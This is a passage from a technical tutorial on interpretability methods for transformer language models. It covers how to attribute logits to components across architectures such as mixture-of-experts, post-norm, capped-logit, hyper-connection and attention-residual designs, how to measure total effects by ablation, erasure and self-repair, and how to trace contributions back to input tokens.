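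where $g_e$ is the gate's weight for expert $e$. Each active expert gets one term, and a neuron inside a routed expert contributes $g_e\, a_k\, (\hat{u} \cdot w_k)$. The layer's total needs nothing new frozen, but splitting it among experts means holding both the selection and the weights $g_e$ fixed. A change earlier in the network can switch a token to different experts, whose terms were zero in the original run. The first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 are an exception, because a fixed function of the token's ID chooses the experts there.

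### Normalised outputs and post-norm

OLMo 2 normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Norm}(f(x))$$

The vector to attribute is the one after this normalisation. If your software saves $f(x)$ instead, the saved vectors won't add up to the final stream. Splitting the layer into heads also requires freezing the layer's own divisor $s_o$. For RMSNorm with gain $\gamma_o$, head $k$ then contributes $\gamma_o \odot h^k / s_o$. Doubling every head's raw output would leave the layer's contribution unchanged, so the size of a raw output is a poor measure of how much the head contributed.

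Post-norm models such as the original transformer need a larger correction, because each block normalises the whole stream after adding to it. Let $D_i$ stand for the normalisation after block $i$ with its scale frozen: subtract the mean, divide by $\sigma_i$ and multiply by the gain $\gamma_i$. With $n$ blocks, the last normalisation $D_n$ plays the part of the final normalisation, and its input is

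$$x = D_{n-1} \cdots D_1\, x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} D_{n-1} \cdots D_i\, f_i + f_n$$

plus the biases, where the bias of normalisation $i$ passes through $D_{i+1}$ to $D_{n-1}$. Each term therefore carries a product of frozen scales and gains, with more factors the earlier the block.

The factors can shrink early terms a great deal. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, write the factor for one post-norm step as

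$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2 + 2\sigma_{\text{in,out}}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the standard deviations of the block's input and output, and $\sigma_{\text{in,out}}$ is their covariance. Suppose both standard deviations are 1, the covariance is zero and all gains are one. Every normalisation then divides by $\sqrt{2}$. The original transformer's decoder has 18 blocks, so the first block's output would reach the unembedding at $1/512$ of its original size and the last block's at about 0.71. Leaving out these factors would make the early layers look hundreds of times too important.

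### Capped logits

Some models limit the size of their logits. Google's Gemma 2, for example, passes each raw logit $\tilde{z}$ through

$$z = K \tanh(\tilde{z}/K)$$

with $K = 30$. The cap is nonlinear, so the value to divide among components is $\tilde{z}$. The cap never changes the order of the tokens, but it does shrink the differences between them. If "Paris" has a raw logit of 14 and "Rome" 12, the capped logits are about 13.07 and 11.40, and the lead falls from 2 to 1.67.

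Capping also means that adding the same amount to every logit can change the probabilities, which it can't do in an uncapped model. If a component adds 10 to both raw logits, its contribution to the raw difference is zero, but the capped lead falls to 1.17. When using logit differences on a capped model, it therefore helps to check the contributions to the individual logits too.

### Hyper-connections

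Zhu and colleagues, at ByteDance, replaced the single stream with $n$ parallel streams, usually four, which all start as copies of the embedding. Each block takes a weighted sum of the streams as its input, so attention and MLP layers keep their normal width. The model then mixes the streams with an $n \times n$ matrix and adds the block's output to each stream with its own weight. If $X_\ell$ holds one stream per row after block $\ell$,

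$$X_\ell = B_\ell\, X_{\ell-1} + p_\ell\, f_\ell^\top$$

where $B_\ell$ is the mixing matrix, $p_\ell$ the column of $n$ write weights and $f_\ell$ the block's output. In the dynamic version, which Zhu and colleagues use by default, the model computes these weights afresh for every token. Holding them at their values from the run and substituting repeatedly gives

$$X_L = B_L \cdots B_1\, X_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} B_L \cdots B_{\ell+1}\, p_\ell\, f_\ell^\top$$

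which is the unrolled form in Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*. At the end the model has to combine the streams into one vector. If it uses weights $r$, then

$$x = k_0\, x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} k_\ell\, f_\ell, \qquad k_\ell = r^\top B_L \cdots B_{\ell+1}\, p_\ell$$

and $k_0 = r^\top B_L \cdots B_1 \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The mixing acts across streams and never within a vector, so all the new machinery reduces to a single number $k_\ell$ per block. Computing these numbers is cheap. Start with the row $r^\top$ and work backwards, multiplying by $p_\ell$ to get $k_\ell$ and then by $B_\ell$ to move to the block before.

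The mixing drops out altogether if two conditions hold: the columns of every $B_\ell$ sum to one, and the model simply adds the streams at the end, so $r = \mathbf{1}$. The first condition means $\mathbf{1}^\top B_\ell = \mathbf{1}^\top$, so the row of ones passes through every mixing matrix unchanged and

$$k_\ell = \mathbf{1}^\top p_\ell$$

Each block's coefficient is then the sum of its write weights. The embedding's coefficient is $n$, because the model starts with $n$ copies of it.

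For example, take two streams that hold one number each and start at 2. Block 1 doesn't mix, and writes an output of 2 with weights 1 and 0.5, giving $(4, 3)$. Block 2 mixes with

$$B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

and writes an output of 4 with weights 0.5 and 0.5, so the streams end at $(5.75, 5.25)$.

| Term | Streams added | Streams weighted 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
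| Embedding | $2 \times 2 = 4$ | $1 \times 2 = 2$ |
| Block 1 | $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ | $0.825 \times 2 = 1.65$ |
| Block 2 | $1 \times 4 = 4$ | $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ |
| Total | 11 | 5.65 |

In the first column you can ignore $B_2$. In the second, ignoring it would change block 1's coefficient from 0.825 to 0.9 and the total to 5.8.

### Whether the mixing drops out in published models

The original hyper-connections meet only one of the two conditions. Zhu and colleagues add the streams at the end and initialise each mixing matrix to the identity, but nothing keeps its columns summing to one during training. Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model with these connections and multiplied its mixing matrices together. The largest row or column sums of the products peaked at around 3,000, and training became unstable.

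Their remedy, *manifold-constrained hyper-connections* (mHC), forces each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, with non-negative entries and every row and column summing to one. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that the average of the streams then behaves exactly like an ordinary residual network, which is another form of the first condition.

The constraint holds only approximately. The model alternately rescales the columns and the rows, and stops after 20 rounds. The last step rescales the rows, so the rows sum to one but the columns, which matter here, only nearly do. *mHC-lite* points out that such gaps can accumulate with depth. Xie and colleagues measured column sums of up to about 1.6 in products of many matrices, so in the worst case an output written to one stream would count about 1.6 times instead of once. An output spread evenly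 over all the streams keeps its exact weight because the rows sum to one.

Both released DeepSeek-V4 models, Pro and Flash, use mHC with four streams and also fail the second condition. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a separate learned head combines the streams before the final RMSNorm. MindStudio's *deepseek v4 adaptation design* lists the head's steps as a root-mean-square normalisation, a linear map, a sigmoid and a weighted sum, so the weights depend on the token. Raschka says DeepSeek V4.1-Flash instead combines the streams using the last block's input weights. *mHC-SSM* (2026), which applies mHC to state space models, also learns its final weights.

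The decomposition for DeepSeek-V4 therefore has to keep the mixing matrices and compute $k_\ell$ in full. How much the matrices matter depends on how unequal the final weights are. If the matrices were exactly doubly stochastic, $k_\ell$ would lie between the smallest and the largest final weight, each multiplied by the sum of the block's write weights. Repeated mixing also evens out the streams, so the final weights should matter most for the last few blocks.

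The write weights always affect a block's contribution. In DeepSeek-V4, each weight lies between 0 and 2 and their sum between 0 and 8, so two blocks with identical outputs can make very different contributions. In an ablation by Xie and colleagues, the mixing accounted for most of the reduction in loss from hyper-connections (0.022 of 0.027).

Interpretability research on these models is only beginning. In March 2026, *Ablate and Rescue* named the lack of public pretrained mHC models as an obstacle. DeepSeek-V4 has since removed that obstacle.

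### Attention residuals

The team behind the Kimi models took a different route. In a pre-norm model the stream grows with depth, so any one layer's share of it shrinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the Kimi team call this dilution, and that they replaced the running sum with attention over earlier layers. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out the method, layer $\ell$ receives

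$$a_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell,i}\, f_i, \qquad \alpha_{\ell,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_\ell \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(f_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} \exp\big(q_\ell \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(f_j)\big)}$$

where $f_0$ is the embedding, $f_i$ the output of layer $i$ and $q_\ell$ a learned vector. The model stores every output unchanged, so there is no product of matrices to unroll. If the final normalisation receives a mix of the same kind, with weights $\alpha_i$, component $i$ contributes $\alpha_i\, (\hat{u} \cdot f_i)$. If the model adds the outputs at the end instead, all the weights are one.

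A direct contribution uses only the final weights. These sum to one, so removing an output raises the weights of all the others, much as removing a component changes the final scale. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) runs several softmaxes over the earlier outputs, so each component needs more than one weight.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so the block version adds up the outputs within a group of layers and gives each group one weight. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses groups of eight, counting attention and mixture-of-experts layers separately. You can still split a group's contribution among its eight layers, using the same $\alpha$ for each.

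### The corrections in one table

All the designs also need the final scale frozen, as in a plain model.

| Design | What changes in the sum | What else must be frozen | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel blocks | Nothing; only the MLP's input differs | Nothing | Pythia |
| Mixture of experts | One term per active expert, times its gate | Expert selection and gate weights | DeepSeek-V4 |
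| Normalised outputs | Each term is the vector after its norm | The layer's own divisor, if you split the layer | OLMo 2 |
| Post-norm | Each term passes through every later norm | All the norms' divisors | Original transformer |
| Capped logits | The terms add up to the logit before the cap | Nothing | Gemma 2 |
| Hyper-connections | Each term has a coefficient $k_\ell$ | Mixing and write weights | Zhu and colleagues' OLMo variants |
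| mHC | The same, with nearly doubly stochastic mixing | Mixing, write and final weights | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Attention residuals | Each term has a weight $\alpha_i$ | Final attention weights | AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base |

### Checking the terms against the logit

The two-stage check for plain models works for every design here, with two changes. The first stage sums the vectors $M_c\, c$, and for a capped model, the second stage checks the total against the raw logit.

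You can often identify the mistake from the gap. If the gap is a multiple of the embedding in a multi-stream model, you probably counted the embedding once instead of $n$ times. If it appears only at mixture-of-experts layers, you may have saved the experts' outputs before the gate scaled them. In an mHC model, you can also run the check without the mixing to measure how much error that shortcut introduces on your prompts.

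Checking that the terms add up to the logits won't catch a mistake about whether attention and MLP layers run in parallel. A Pythia model's terms add up correctly even if you wrongly assume that each MLP layer responds to the attention layer in the same block. The mistake only shows up when you try to explain where the MLP's output came from.

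## Testing contributions by removing components

To find out what the model would do without one of these terms, you have to replace the component's output and run the later layers again. The component's *total effect* is the resulting drop in the target. It differs from the contribution and the direct effect in what you recompute:

| Measure | Outputs of later layers | Final scale |
|---|---|---|
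| Contribution | From the original run | From the original run |
| Direct effect | From the original run | Recomputed |
| Total effect | Recomputed | Recomputed |

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) use "direct effect" for the frozen-scale measure, which is called a contribution below.

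In the four-vector example, attention 1 contributes 1.2 to A's lead over B, and its direct effect is also 1.2. Suppose MLP 1 partly depends on attention 1's output. When you replace that output with zeros, MLP 1 writes $(-1, 0, 1, 0)$ instead of $(-1, 2, 1, 0)$, and attention 2 writes the same vector as before. The final stream is then $(4, 2, 4, 0)$, the scale is 3, and A still leads B by 0.67. The total effect is 0.53, less than half attention 1's contribution.

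You can see where the rest went by computing the contributions in both runs with the original scale of 5:

| Source | Original run | Attention 1 removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Attention 1 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| MLP 1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Attention 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Scale falls from 5 to 3 | | 0.27 | +0.27 |
| A's lead | 1.2 | 0.67 | −0.53 |

MLP 1 offsets a third of the loss by lowering A's logit less, and the final normalisation offsets some more by dividing by a smaller number.

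### The procedure

1. Run the model on the prompt, save every component's output and the final scale, and compute the contributions.
2. Choose a replacement for the output of the component you want to test.
3. Run the model again with the replacement in place, and let all later layers compute as usual. The drop in the target is the total effect.
4. Compute every later component's contribution in the second run, using the scale from the first, and subtract its original contribution.
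5. Add these changes to the change in the tested component's own contribution. The remainder of the change in the target comes from the final scale.

Step 4 takes no extra runs, and it is the most informative part because you can't tell from the total effect alone whether a component did little or something else made up for its absence.

Replacing a component's output $c$ with a nonzero $\tilde{c}$ removes only part of its contribution. The component's own term changes by $\hat{u} \cdot (c - \tilde{c})$, so this is the number to compare with the total effect. McGrath and colleagues say that $\hat{u} \cdot \tilde{c}$ is usually negligible if you choose the replacement well, but you can check this with one dot product.

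### Choosing the replacement value

An appendix to *The Hydra Effect* lists four options:

| Replacement | What the later layers receive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the component | The model may never produce such a stream by itself |
| Mean | The component's average output over many prompts | The average may not resemble any real output |
| Noise | Its output when the input has random noise added | The noise level is arbitrary |
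| Resampled | Its output on another prompt | Results vary a lot with the prompt |

McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled method, because every replacement is an output that the component really produces. You can also take the replacements from prompts that match the original except in the feature you are studying. Resampling runs the model once for each replacement and averages the effects, whereas mean replacement averages the outputs first and runs the model once. The two methods can give different answers, even with many replacements, because the later layers are nonlinear.

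The choice of replacement also affects the final normalisation's scale. Rushing and Nanda removed one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, on 99% when they used the mean, and on all of them when they used zeros. Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so no layer comes after this one and only the final normalisation can change in response. Replacing the output of another head in the same layer with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three replacements changed the scale by similar amounts.

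Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, have a more basic objection, which is that none of the usual replacements removes a known amount of signal. Suppose a neuron has activation $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. They place any replacement value $v$ on a scale:

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

We can measure activations on a scale where the original activation is 1, the opposite prompt's activation is −1, and the midpoint, which carries no information about the answer, is 0. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart, replacing it with zero puts the true statement at −4, far beyond the value for the opposite answer. It puts the false statement at +4, which strengthens the signal you meant to remove. The average activation over a balanced dataset is close to neutral overall, but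 it can be far from the midpoint of an individual pair.

A large effect may also result simply from disturbing the model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes controlling for this by repeating the test with random replacements that disturb the stream by the same amount but are unrelated to what the block computed. In the image model it studies, how much later blocks compensated depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

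### Erasure in a four-layer model

A component can have a large contribution but a small total effect if later components write the negative of its output. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that models do this to free up space in the residual stream. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a width of 512. In what they call *erasure*, a component writes a vector, later components use it, and another component then takes it as input and writes a negative version.

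To follow a vector $b$ through the network, they use the *projection ratio*

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

If $a$ is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means that $b$ is fully present, and 0 means that nothing remains along the direction of $b$. If $a$ is another component's output, a ratio of −0.5 means that this component cancels half of $b$.

They tracked every component's output on 300 random samples of the training data. The most striking case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2). Its ratio stayed at about 1 from when it wrote to the stream until after the MLP in layer 1. The attention heads in layer 2 then reduced the ratio to 0.12. Six of these eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. In a quarter of cases they removed more than 112.8%.

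The six heads might have written those vectors even without L0H2's output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the stream that the six heads use to compute their values, and changed nothing else. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depends on L0H2's output. The ratio still fell in later layers, so components there also erase some of L0H2's output.

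The contributions show the same cancellation. L0H2's contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at each position had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasing heads' contribution, counting only the part of their output that depends on L0H2. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's contribution. The layer sum includes both terms, so the total is correct, but someone who looked only at L0H2's term could wrongly conclude that the head matters for the prediction.

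### Four prompts with a misleading contribution

Janiak and colleagues then looked for cases where someone would make this mistake. They picked four tokens whose unembedding rows line up with L0H2's output, and wrote prompts for which the model correctly predicts them:

| End of the prompt | Top two predictions | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "either on the top or on the" | "bottom", "top" | 1.07 |
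| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State", "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class, up to "def" | "__", "get" | 3.02 |
| "the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church", "church" | 0.94 |

In each case L0H2 makes a sizeable contribution to the first token's lead, but replacing the head's input with 300 unrelated texts left that contribution about the same. The same replacement changed the contribution a lot for the head that contributed most on each prompt. L0H2 is therefore probably not working out that the opposite of "top" is "bottom", although the first prompt alone could give that impression.

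This proves that L0H2 isn't using the prompt to choose "bottom". The head could still affect the choice by favouring "bottom" by the same amount on every prompt. The evidence that this effect is small comes from the erasing heads, which Janiak and colleagues measured on other text. Replacing the head's output with zero on these four prompts would have tested the effect directly.

They recommend measuring total effects alongside contributions and using varied prompts with different correct answers, because a constant preference for one token then tends to average out. They stress that they studied one head in one small model, and that other components and larger models may behave differently.

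### Do larger models erase too?

There is good evidence that layers in larger models produce outputs that oppose each other, but less evidence that they erase information selectively. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers, combining attention and MLP. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), it averaged about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

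Patrawala and colleagues also changed how much of a layer's output the next layer received. Doubling that output made the next layer write more strongly in the opposite direction. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. So erasure and compensation can both come from one layer's response to its input. They suggest that each layer writes several candidate features and the next one removes the wrong ones, but they say they did not test this.

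A month later, the reply *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gave a less interesting but better-supported explanation. It traced the cancellation to the gates in gated MLPs. SiLU, the gate function in Llama-style models, is slightly negative for negative inputs, so a "closed" gate still lets through a small negative multiple of the neuron's input. Many neurons write in roughly the same direction they read from, so they subtract a little of that direction when their gates are closed.

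If a layer were selectively correcting the previous one, it should reduce that layer's actual output more than it reduces other vectors of the same kind. In all ten gated models examined, the MLP reduced the previous layer's output slightly less than it reduced the same layer's output from another token. Averaged over directions, an MLP cancelled 15% to 46% of whatever was in its input.

They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The average cosine went from −0.184 to +0.021, while the same training with an unchanged gate left it at −0.170. The model's loss was also 0.165 higher. Llama-3.2-1B changed in the same way.

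Cancellation is not universal in current designs. OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, both mixtures of experts, had slightly positive cosines. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested directions rather than recognisable features, so a model could still erase features selectively, as GELU-4L does. But some cancellation is expected by default in a gated model, so a later layer writing against an earlier one is weak evidence that the earlier output was wrong or no longer needed.

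### Self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model

A later component can also take over when an earlier one is removed, as the backup heads in the indirect-object task do. Researchers call this *self-repair*. The term usually also covers cases where a later component that normally erases some of an earlier component's output erases less once the earlier component is removed.

McGrath and colleagues tested each layer's contribution in a 32-layer Chinchilla-type model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the layer's output at the last position with its output on 15 other prompts from the dataset and measured the effect on the centred logit of the model's top prediction.

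For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the contribution, and the two measures were only weakly related except in the late layers. You would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer takes away what it wrote and may also disrupt the layers after it. Recomputing the later layers' contributions explained the smaller effect. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less.

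They then did this for every layer and prompt, adding up the changes in all later contributions. The result depended on depth:

- Removing an early layer had a large total effect, although early layers contribute almost nothing directly.
- In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.
- At layer 23, a straight line relating the removed layer's contribution to the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all the compensation there came from MLP layers writing less against the answer.
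- The last layers had few or no layers after them to compensate.

The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the removed contribution it restored. Compensation was incomplete at every layer after layer 13.

*The Hydra Effect* also gives two toy models that help separate erasure from self-repair. Let a component write $x$, with $x = u$ in a normal run, and let the output be $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later component's contribution. With erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always zero. With self-repair, $f$ is zero when $x$ is intact and $u$ when it is missing, so $y$ is always $u$. The total effect of $x$ is zero in both cases, but in the normal run an erasing component has a negative contribution, while a backup component contributes little or nothing.

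Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, because disabling random parts of a model during training favors redundancy. The Chinchilla-type model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it could still have encouraged it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, but they call this conjecture.

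### How noisy the effect is

Whole layers and factual prompts might be a special case. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed individual attention heads from several models on ordinary text from their training distribution, using resampled outputs. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{contribution removed} - \text{total effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. In the four-vector example it is 0.67. Self-repair can be negative for a head with a positive contribution, which means that the later layers added less to the logit without the head, so the logit fell by more than the head's own contribution.

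Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B showed self-repair on average, but too inconsistently to support a simple rule such as "late heads lose 70% of their effect". For a single head in Pythia-410M, the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads with substantial contributions showed no clear relation between contribution and total effect.

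This makes it hard to correct a total effect by a standard factor. It matters less when the goal is only to find the important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they still stand out when their measured effects shrink. Borderline components may be misclassified.

### How much comes from the final normalisation

Some of the repair comes from the final normalization rather than from later layers. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the removed head contributed 0.5. If the scale that the final normalization divides by falls by 2%, the new logit is about $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, so the drop is 0.31 instead of 0.5. This small change makes up for more than a third of the loss because it affects the whole logit.

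Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's contribution on average, in many layers of several models, though they say this figure indicates a direction and isn't precise. They used only the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most, and they capped the percentage for each token between 0 and 100 because a few extreme values otherwise dominated the average. In places they also describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

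Comparing the total effect with the direct effect, rather than with the contribution, removes most of this part. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the normalisation during the test or not using zeros as replacements.

Much of the rest came from a small number of neurons. When the researchers removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of a head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. In the Pythia test, no neuron was among the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens, so you can't make a fixed list of a model's repair neurons.

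### Whether components react to a loss

Ahmad and colleagues argue that components that seem to "repair" damage are responding to a signal they already respond to in the normal run, rather than detecting the damage. They tested this in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B by asking the models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of values between their normal activation and their activation for the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component supported the answer.

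A spare component that switches on after a loss should do nothing until the signal drops below some level and then jump, whereas a component that always responds to the signal should change steadily. Within the range of natural activations, most changes were nearly linear. Lines fitted to three settings explained 65% to 91% of the variation at settings left out of the fit, depending on the model. Of 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the core neurons, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those supported the answer more as the core signal weakened. The paper calls these counterweights. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

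This fits the late MLP layers in *The Hydra Effect* and the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found. Ahmad and colleagues also claim that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda think is unlikely. One true-or-false task with one answer position isn't enough to settle this, particularly since Ahmad and colleagues picked their 81 directions because the output weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Still, their result is a good reason to check what a component does in the normal run before describing it as a backup.

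They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two numbers are compatible because giving a neuron the activation of the opposite answer needn't reduce the residual stream's norm, whereas removing a head's output usually does.

Other work finds similar behaviour elsewhere. Edin and colleagues report self-repair between attention scores in Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models. Attention weights sum to one, so lowering one score moves weight to other positions, and if one of those holds the same information, the head's output may hardly change. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in models that predict from tables of data. In one, TabPFN 2.5, predictions often recovered by the final layer after a skip in the middle or later layers, but usually not after a skip in the early layers.

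### Total effects don't add up

Contributions sum to the logit, but the total effects of removing components one at a time need not sum to the effect of removing them together. *Accordion* (2026) gives an example from a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a combined 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is the unit of loss when you use natural logarithms). Removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. For layers 7, 11 and 15, the separate increases summed to 16.32, close to the 16.49 from removing all three together.

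Backup components would produce the opposite pattern. If either of two heads can do a job, removing one has little effect and removing both has a large effect. In a chain where each component depends on the others, removing any one has nearly as much effect as removing all of them, so the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect. The paper rightly says that a mismatch of this kind doesn't identify a compensation mechanism by itself. Testing for a suspected backup requires removing it together with the component it might replace.

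### Reading the two measures together

Choosing components by contribution alone tends to give you too many. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compared the methods on transformers that find formulas to fit data, and the circuits based on contributions were consistently larger than those based on replacing outputs. There was also no obvious place to set the cut-off. Choosing by total effect alone can leave out components that others cover for. With both measures, the next step depends on the combination:

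| Contribution | Total effect | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Later components erase the output | Whether they already have opposing contributions in the normal run |
| High | Low | Later components make up for the loss | Which contributions rise after the removal |
| High | Low | The final scale falls | The direct effect |
| High | Low | The output is nearly the same on every prompt, so the replacement resembles it | The replacement's own contribution, or a zero replacement |
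| Low | High | Later components depend on the output | Which contributions fall after the removal |
| Low | High | The component acts through the final scale | The direct effect |
| Low | High | The replacement disrupts the model | A random replacement of the same size |
| High | High | The component writes to the logit and little offsets it | Whether later contributions stay about the same, since losses and repairs can cancel |
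| Low | Low | The component doesn't matter here, or it is a backup | Removing it together with the component it might replace |

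## Following contributions back through earlier layers

A component's contribution to a logit doesn't explain why the component produced that output. Suppose an MLP layer adds 2 to the logit of "Paris". The layer's output depends on the residual stream it received, which is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. You can therefore divide the 2 among those components, then divide each share among the components before it, and so on back to the embeddings.

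Tracing a head's contribution back to earlier components is easy if its attention weights and normalisation scale are fixed, because each component's share is then a dot product. Methods differ mainly in how they handle the nonlinear steps, which are the attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP activations.

### Dividing a nonlinear output

In the two-block example, $f_2(y) = \max(0, y-2)$ receives 1 from $y_0$ and 2 from $f_1$, and outputs 1. If we hold the ReLU active, this output splits into 1 from $y_0$, 2 from $f_1$ and −2 from the bias. Since $f_1(y_0) = 2y_0$, the network's final value of 4 splits into 6 from $y_0$ and −2 from the bias.

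The split is exact for this input, but it may not predict what happens if $y_0$ changes. At $y_0 = 0.5$, the second block receives 1.5 and outputs zero, so the network outputs 1.5. Holding the ReLU active would instead give $6 \times 0.5 - 2 = 1$.

An equally exact split ignores the bias and divides the second block's output in proportion to its inputs, giving 1/3 to $y_0$ and 2/3 to $f_1$. Both splits add up to 1, so you can't choose between them by checking the total. The first split follows the block's slope at this input, while the second never gives an input more than the whole output when all the inputs have the same sign.

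Products cause a similar problem. If a gated neuron multiplies a gate value of 2 by another number, 3, its output is 6. Holding either factor fixed assigns all 6 to the other. Counting both in full would give 12, so a method that follows both needs weights, such as one half each. The same problem arises in attention heads, which multiply attention weights by values.

### Tracing a logit to input tokens with ALTI-Logit

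*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method that avoids splitting the MLP layers. It first computes how much each source position adds to the logit through each attention layer. By the middle layers, the residual stream at a position contains information from several tokens, so the method also has to estimate how much each token contributes to it.

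To follow contributions back through earlier layers, the method treats each stream as a weighted average of the streams one layer earlier, with weights that sum to one. Multiplying these weights through the layers estimates each input token's share of a stream. In the paper's example, two streams add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first stream and a quarter of the second, so its estimated contribution to the logit is $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$.

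A token's share of a stream may differ from its share of that stream's effect on the logits. If a stream is half "Once" and half "upon", a head might use only the part that came from "Once", but ALTI-Logit would still divide the credit equally between the two tokens.

The researchers tested whether the method identifies the word that determines which form is grammatical, such as a singular subject that requires "has" instead of "have". It ranked these words higher than gradient methods or token deletion did. But a simpler version that skipped the mixing step did about as well, except when the important word was far from the prediction. The test assumes that the model relies on the same word as the grammatical rule.

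### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, build a graph of the streams and the vectors that components add to them:

1. Run the model once and save its activations.
2. Start from the final stream at the last position.
3. Write this stream as a sum. An MLP layer's output is one vector, and an attention layer gives one vector for each head and source position, with the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed. The stream before the layer is another term.
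4. Score each vector $z$ by how close it is to the sum $y$, using $\max(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z - y \rVert_1,\, 0)$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Divide by the total of these scores to get the vector's importance.
5. Keep the vectors whose importance is above a threshold, move to the streams they came from, and repeat.

A vector's importance measures its contribution to the residual stream, not to a logit. In the four-vector example, attention 2 added $(3, 2, 1, 0)$ to produce the final stream $(8, 4, 4, 2)$. Its score is $18 - 12 = 6$, against 12 for the stream before it, so its importance is 1/3. MLP 1 likewise has an importance of 0.2 at the step where it writes, although it reduces A's lead over B. These numbers would be the same whichever output token you asked about, so the method can't explain why a model prefers "Paris" to "Rome".

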